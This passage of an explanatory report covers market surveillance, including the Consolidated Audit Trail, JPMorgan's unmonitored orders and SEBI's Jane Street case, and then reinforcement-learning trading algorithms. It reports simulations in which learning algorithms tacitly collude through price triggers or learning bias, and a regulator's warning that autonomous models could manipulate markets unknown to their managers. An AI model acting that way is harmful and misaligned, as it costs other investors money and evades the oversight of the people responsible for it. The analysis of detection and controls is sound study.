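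The delay doesn't show that finding such a pattern in data takes nearly five years, because the exchange had questioned Sarao about cancelled orders before the crash. Investigators also had to gather evidence of his intent, and prosecutors then had to extradite him from Britain. But poor data slowed the regulators down in 2010. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC at the time and later the SEC, recalled in a statement that regulators had no readily available consolidated record of orders during the crash. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule to create one (Gensler, 2023).

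### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC adopted the rule that led to the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a database of orders in US shares and options. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges and FINRA did not report that the system was complete until July 2024.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records when a broker receives an order, where the broker sends it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to an exchange and 400 to another broker. Each firm reports its part with an identifying code, and the CAT uses the codes to link the reports into one history of the order. It also gives each customer an anonymous identifier, so regulators can follow someone who uses several brokers. Since January 2026, the CAT has not had to collect names or other customer details, and regulators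 must ask brokers for them.

FINRA uses the data to look for spoofing, insider trading and other abuse. The SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Asquith says the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" detection. FINRA is well placed to judge this, but one of its subsidiaries operates the system, and her letter includes no detection rates from before and after the CAT was introduced.

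In 2016, the designers of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) plan expected the system to process 58 billion records a day. By 2024 it was processing 154 trillion events a year, or about 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated that the CAT would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. At 2024 volumes, that comes to about $1.60 per million events. Recording an order costs very little, but the total is large because there are so many. Building the system had also cost more than $500 million by mid-2025, according to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025), and brokers pay their own reporting costs.

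The 2026 budget for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is about $156 million. One cost-saving change the SEC (2026) approved in March lets the operators delete data more than three years old, which could hinder slow investigations. If the same rule had applied to Sarao's orders, the records of the crash could have been deleted almost two years before prosecutors charged him, unless investigators had already saved them. The CAT doesn't cover futures, so it wouldn't have contained his orders anyway, and regulators would still have to combine data from separate systems to trace another crash that spread from futures to shares.

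#### Who pays for it, and who may use it

In July 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the CAT's funding model. It objected that exchanges and FINRA could pass all their CAT costs on to brokers while keeping control of the budget, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the database intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The SEC approved a new model in March 2026. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third, but the CAT can't bill brokers after 31 March 2028. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a brokers' association have challenged this model too. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused to suspend it while the case proceeds.

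A separate lawsuit seeks to shut the CAT down. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) argues that collecting every investor's trades without suspicion violates the US Constitution, and that Congress never authorised it. The SEC maintains that it has the authority. The case has been on hold for much of its history, and in July 2026 the SEC asked to keep it on hold for another six months.

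On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same data. Investors would probably still bear much of the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges and FINRA, according to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*. The proposal is open for public comment, and the current rules remain in force. Accounting Today reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had said in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

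### The orders JPMorgan didn't check

A firm can also miss abuse because some of its own orders never reach its surveillance system. In March 2024, two US banking regulators fined JPMorgan for failing to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million. In May, the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but credited the bank with $100 million for what it had paid the other regulators.

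The CFTC's case was mainly about one US exchange, where JPMorgan left billions of order messages out of its surveillance between 2014 and 2021. Most came from a few algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. JPMorgan hadn't checked whether the data was complete because it assumed that data arriving directly from an exchange would be.

No alert rule can flag an order that isn't in the data, so better rules wouldn't have helped. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the violations in its records, but 30% of orders are missing. If violations are spread evenly across all orders, it will catch only 63% of them. Missing orders also produce no alerts, so the gap looks like good behaviour. The remedy is to compare the number of messages the exchange has for the firm each day with the number in the surveillance system, which is much simpler than detecting manipulation. JPMorgan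 said it found no employee misconduct when it reviewed the missing data, but it couldn't have known that before the review.

### Jane Street in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has the trading orders of Jane Street, a large US trading firm, but the two sides disagree about how to interpret them. On 3 July 2025, SEBI accused the firm of manipulating share indices, chiefly the Bank Nifty, which tracks Indian bank shares. Without first hearing Jane Street's side, SEBI issued an interim order barring the firm from trading until it deposited ₹4,843 crore (₹48.4 billion, or roughly $560 million) in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month.

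SEBI alleges that on certain days when options expired, Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up, while building a larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures. On 17 January 2024, according to SEBI's order, the firm bought about ₹4,370 crore of shares and futures while its options position was equivalent to about ₹32,115 crore, more than seven times as much. It lost about ₹62 crore on the shares and futures and made about ₹735 crore on the options.

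A surveillance system that monitored only the shares would have shown a trader losing money, which is not an obvious sign of manipulation. To detect the alleged scheme, it would have had to link trades in shares, futures and options across the four Jane Street companies that SEBI named. From January 2023 to March 2025, the group made ₹44,358 crore on index options and lost about ₹7,700 crore in the other markets, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). SEBI treated only about 13% of the net profit as unlawful.

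Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling a near equivalent where it is expensive. If options imply a higher price for the index than the shares do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to bet against the index. The alleged scheme begins with the same trades. SEBI's strongest evidence against Jane Street's explanation is the difference in size between the two sides, which an arbitrageur would normally keep roughly equal. Jane Street's lawyers reply that bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*.

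The firm also relies on two earlier reviews, by India's National Stock Exchange and SEBI's surveillance department. According to The New Indian Express' *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, the firm says that SEBI's department found no evidence of manipulation in 48 of the 53 periods it examined, and that the exchange reached a similar result. If so, the result can depend heavily on what investigators look for. But the department's finding doesn't clear the other five periods, and the reviews went only as far as April 2024, whereas SEBI's order covers trading up to March 2025.

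Part of the dispute is over the specification. In February 2025, the exchange warned Jane Street about large positions. The firm's lawyer says it stopped trading for a few weeks and asked what "large" meant but never got an answer, although an internal SEBI report had mentioned a limit of about ₹500 crore. He also accuses SEBI of deciding after the fact which periods to examine for "extended marking the close", SEBI's term for one of the alleged strategies. These arguments appear in Tiwari, *Jane Street to SAT*.

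Jane Street has asked India's Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over more documents, including order logs with times, prices, quantities and the firms on the other side of each trade. SEBI calls this a "fishing" inquiry. It says it has already supplied everything it relied on, and that Jane Street should explain its trades. Oral hearings ended on 8 October 2026. On 21 October, both sides submitted written responses and the tribunal reserved its decision, according to *Jane Street appeal* (Tiwari, 2026). The decision will settle only which documents the firm gets. More than 15 months after the interim order, SEBI was still investigating whether Jane Street had manipulated the market.

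## What changes when trading algorithms learn for themselves?

SEBI can ask Jane Street to explain its trades because people at the firm chose the strategy. If a firm's algorithm learned its strategy on its own, the firm may be unable to explain the trades.

A programmed market maker follows rules that someone wrote, such as "if the holding exceeds 500 units, lower both prices by one cent". In *reinforcement learning*, developers choose what the algorithm can observe, which orders it can send and what counts as a reward, usually profit. The algorithm then tries out orders and gradually favours those that earned more reward. In a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, the economist Itay Goldstein (2026) says the new feature of AI-powered trading is that algorithms find their own strategies instead of following instructions.

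An auditor can still read the learning program, but the program may be the same whether the algorithm has learned to make markets or to manipulate them. The strategy is stored in a table or network of numbers, and those numbers change whenever the firm retrains the algorithm.

### A simulated market with two learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether two such algorithms would compete with each other. In each period, their simulated market trades a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option in its last hours. Only the two learning traders know what the asset will be worth. The other participants are:

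- noise traders, who buy or sell at random;
- investors who ignore news, and buy more when the price falls below the asset's average value;
- a market maker, which observes the combined orders of the learning traders and noise traders but can't tell them apart, and sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

Suppose such assets are worth $100 on average, this one is worth $112, and each unit the learning traders buy raises the price by $1. Ignoring noise, their profits are:

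| Units bought by each trader | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competition) | $108 | $16 each |
| 3 and 3 (perfect cartel) | $106 | $18 each |
| 4 and 3 (one breaks ranks) | $107 | $20 and $15 |

Both algorithms earn more if both hold back, but each can raise its own profit further by buying more while the other holds back. A human cartel would normally handle this with an agreement. The algorithms can't communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

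Dou and colleagues measure collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the traders obtain:

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>),

where π is their actual profit, π<sub>N</sub> the profit under competition and π<sub>M</sub> the profit of a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $17.50 each would give Δ = 1.5/2 = 0.75.

The traders use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, x), of the long-run value of sending order x in situation s. The situation consists of the last asset's price and value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

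new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q in the next situation].

In the main experiments, α is 0.01, so each new experience gets a weight of 1%, and ρ, the weight on future profits, is 0.95. The algorithm usually sends the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore, and does so less often over time. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values for each asset and 15 possible orders, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries.

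### Two ways to collude without communicating

In a market with little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations, and the traders earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. To learn why they didn't compete, the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period. It made extra money at the other's expense. In the next period both traded aggressively, which reduced both their profits, and then they held back again.

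Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*. If the price moves unusually far towards the asset's value, one trader has probably stopped cooperating, and everyone trades aggressively for a while as a punishment. The algorithms ignored small price movements but reacted to larger ones in much the same way whatever their size. When the researchers prevented the traders from observing the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

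The algorithms had learned that aggressive orders are most profitable after a large price movement and cautious orders after a moderate one. They needed no concept of punishment, or even information that they had a rival.

Heavy noise trading should prevent this, because a trader can tell little from the price about what the other did. The traders still earned well above the competitive level. This time, when the researchers forced one of them to trade aggressively, the other didn't react. The first trader made extra money, but still held back again in the next period.

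The explanation is a bias in how the algorithms learn. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order just as noise traders are also buying heavily. The price shoots up, the algorithm loses money, and it sharply lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are. It then avoids them, so it never gets the results that would show the loss was bad luck. When good luck makes the estimate too high, the algorithm repeats the order and corrects the estimate. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than those that are too high. The bias is strongest for large orders because their profits depend more on luck. Dou and colleagues call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion through this bias "artificial stupidity".

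Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate. In the example, when Δ = 0.75, each trader buys 3.5 units instead of 4. The price is then $107 instead of $108, so it is wrong by $5 instead of $4. In the simulations, more collusion also made the market less liquid, meaning that random orders changed the market maker's own holding more. Nearly all of the traders' profit came from the investors who ignore news when there was little noise, but about a fifth came from noise traders when noise was heavy.

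A regulator might try to prevent price triggers by restricting what algorithms can remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the learning bias. A firm that discovered this bias was making its algorithm avoid profitable orders could earn more by correcting it, and no rival would retaliate. The firm would have no such reason to remove a price trigger.

### Would this happen in real markets?

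The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade a second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of trading days, and 50 billion would take over 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train such algorithms in simulated markets. But two rival firms would normally use separate simulators, so their algorithms wouldn't have learned by trading against each other.

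Newer learning methods can be much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied two algorithms that set prices for competing sellers, a simpler setting than a financial market. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or a little over two trading days at one decision a second. But only 36% of simulations produced algorithms that had learned to punish a one-period deviation from collusion enough to make it unprofitable.

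Real firms also use different algorithms from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), another pricing experiment, two patient agents based on a language model began sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds. When the researchers paired one of these agents with a Q-learner, sustained collusion never appeared, though each run stopped at 1,000 rounds and collusion might have appeared later. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls it highly unrealistic to give every algorithm the same settings, as most studies do. But its results suggest that differences between pricing algorithms can increase collusion, so regulators can't rely on variety to prevent it.

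Results for market makers also vary. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Rama Cont and Wei Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table. The gap between their bid and ask prices stayed above the competitive level. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), the market makers had different objectives. One whose objective directly opposed a rival's captured a lot of business and narrowed the average gap. The reward a firm chooses for its algorithm may therefore matter as much as the learning method.

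Whether algorithms learn to collude can also depend on the market. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated electricity producers learned to keep prices above the competitive level, particularly when the network's limited capacity restricted who could supply whom. The paper calls its results an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive evidence. In the financial simulations, collusion generally weakened as the number of learning traders rose from two to nine, and many real markets have far more participants. All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it shows that learning algorithms can collude but doesn't establish that they are doing so in real markets.

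### Liability without intent

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so there is no collusion if the researchers report no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than they would under competition, and any of them could gain for one period by deviating at the others' expense. Some economists would also not call the learning bias collusion, because it involves no punishment.

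US antitrust law is closer to Brown's definition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which also applies to securities trading, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and there may be neither between two self-taught algorithms, although their customers pay about the same price as they would pay a cartel.

Laws against manipulation raise a similar problem, because if an algorithm learned that placing and cancelling large orders was profitable, there may be nobody who intended to spoof. The programmer in the Coscia case could testify about what his client had asked for, but the programmer of an algorithm that learns for itself might only be able to say that the client asked for profit. The EU's ban on misleading signals depends less on intent, so it covers this case better. But it isn't obvious what misleading signal two algorithms send when each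 buys a little less than it could.

The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti proposed three changes to EU law in 2022. He would define manipulation by the harm it causes, create several layers of liability for misconduct by AI, and reward private "bounty hunters" for detecting manipulation. A definition based on harm would remove the need to prove intent, but a court would have to establish what prices would have been without the conduct. Dou and colleagues could calculate this because they had designed the market. A regulator would have to estimate it and also distinguish collusion from ordinary caution. A single well-informed trader may lawfully hold back to avoid moving the price, which also makes prices less accurate.

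The case for relying on existing duties is stronger for an algorithm that learns to spoof than for algorithms that collude. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework, which includes holding senior managers accountable. Regulators can already punish a firm for poor controls without proving that anyone meant to cause harm, as the Knight and Citigroup cases show. This approach suits spoofing because the algorithm's owner has the order records and a duty to monitor them. With collusion, two firms could each have sound controls and algorithms that stay within every limit, and still cause harm through the way their algorithms respond to each other.

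### Which controls still work?

Order limits still work on algorithms that learn, because they don't depend on how the algorithm chose the order. A kill function can also cancel a learning algorithm's orders. The firm then needs a tested earlier version to go back to, because restarting with the same learned table would bring back the same behaviour. Neither control would stop the collusion in these simulations, because colluding traders send smaller orders than competing ones.

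#### Tests before use

Replaying old market data can't reveal a price trigger that depends on how rivals respond. A better test would put several learning algorithms in one simulated market and force one to deviate from the behavior they had settled into. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a paper on algorithms that carry out large trades, calls such experiments a natural way to investigate how algorithms collude. But a firm normally has only its own algorithm. A regulator or exchange could test several firms' algorithms together if the firms handed them over, but the firms would probably resist this as strongly as they resisted giving the CFTC their source code.

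A firm could partly test for price triggers on its own by varying only the last price and looking for a point at which the algorithm suddenly becomes more aggressive. It could check every case in a 46,500-entry table, but a neural network with hundreds of inputs has far too many cases to check. A sudden change would also be only a clue, because honest traders react to prices too.

#### Rules about material changes

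ESMA's February 2026 briefing says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining or modifying machine-learning components. A firm that retrains its algorithm once a month can test after each retraining. If the algorithm learns from every trade, there is no obvious moment for a new test. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, no single update changes much, because each keeps 99% of the old estimate. After n updates, though, the value the firm tested has a weight of only 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which falls to half after 69 updates and to 1% after about 460.

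In its passage on AI, ESMA repeats its warning that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. The simplest solution is to stop the algorithm from learning while it trades and to test each retrained version before release, but then the algorithm can't adapt to new conditions between releases. A firm that wants continuous learning could instead run the current version and the last tested version on the same set of situations every day, and suspend trading if their orders differ by more than a preset limit.

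ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but applies their general duties to it. It expects regulators to assess how firms' annual self-assessments account for AI. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of their firm's algorithms, and ESMA infers from this rule that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. For an algorithm that learns to trade, the value of this requirement depends on what counts as an explanation, because staff could accurately describe the reward and the update formula without knowing that the algorithm had learned to punish a rival.

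ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's strict obligations, including human oversight under Article 14, don't apply to it. The list of high-risk uses is open to review every year.

#### Surveillance of one firm at a time

A firm's own surveillance system would show only that its algorithm sometimes trades cautiously and sometimes aggressively. To find a price trigger, an investigator would need several firms' orders, linked in time, and some measure of what each firm knew about the asset's value. The Consolidated Audit Trail could supply the orders for US shares and options, but no order database records what the firms knew. If the collusion came from the learning bias, the firms would not be reacting to each other, so the investigator would have no reaction to detect.

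### How much learning is in use, and can supervisors follow it?

Dou and colleagues cite several signs that reinforcement learning is spreading in finance. Nasdaq has SEC approval for an order type that uses it, digital platforms have introduced trading bots based on it, and leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI. These examples involve different amounts of autonomy. Nasdaq's system adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade, but doesn't choose what to buy or sell.

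In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 75% of UK financial firms already used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered the whole financial sector, including uses such as fraud detection, so it doesn't show what share of trading comes from algorithms that learn. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, named algorithmic trading as a common use of AI in capital markets, but that category could include models that only forecast prices for a conventional algorithm.

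In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more autonomous trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It said they might also collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending it or knowing about it. The committee presented these as possible future risks, not as things it had observed.

Supervisors don't yet have good data on any of this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported in October 2025 that most of these authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use, and that data gaps and a lack of common definitions made this harder. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, and called for AI-specific stress tests.

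Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. EU transaction reports include a code for the algorithm responsible for a trade, but not whether the algorithm learns or when the firm last retrained it. Firms could add both facts to the inventories they already keep. Regulators would need people who understand reinforcement learning to interpret this information, and would have to compete for them with the trading firms they supervise.
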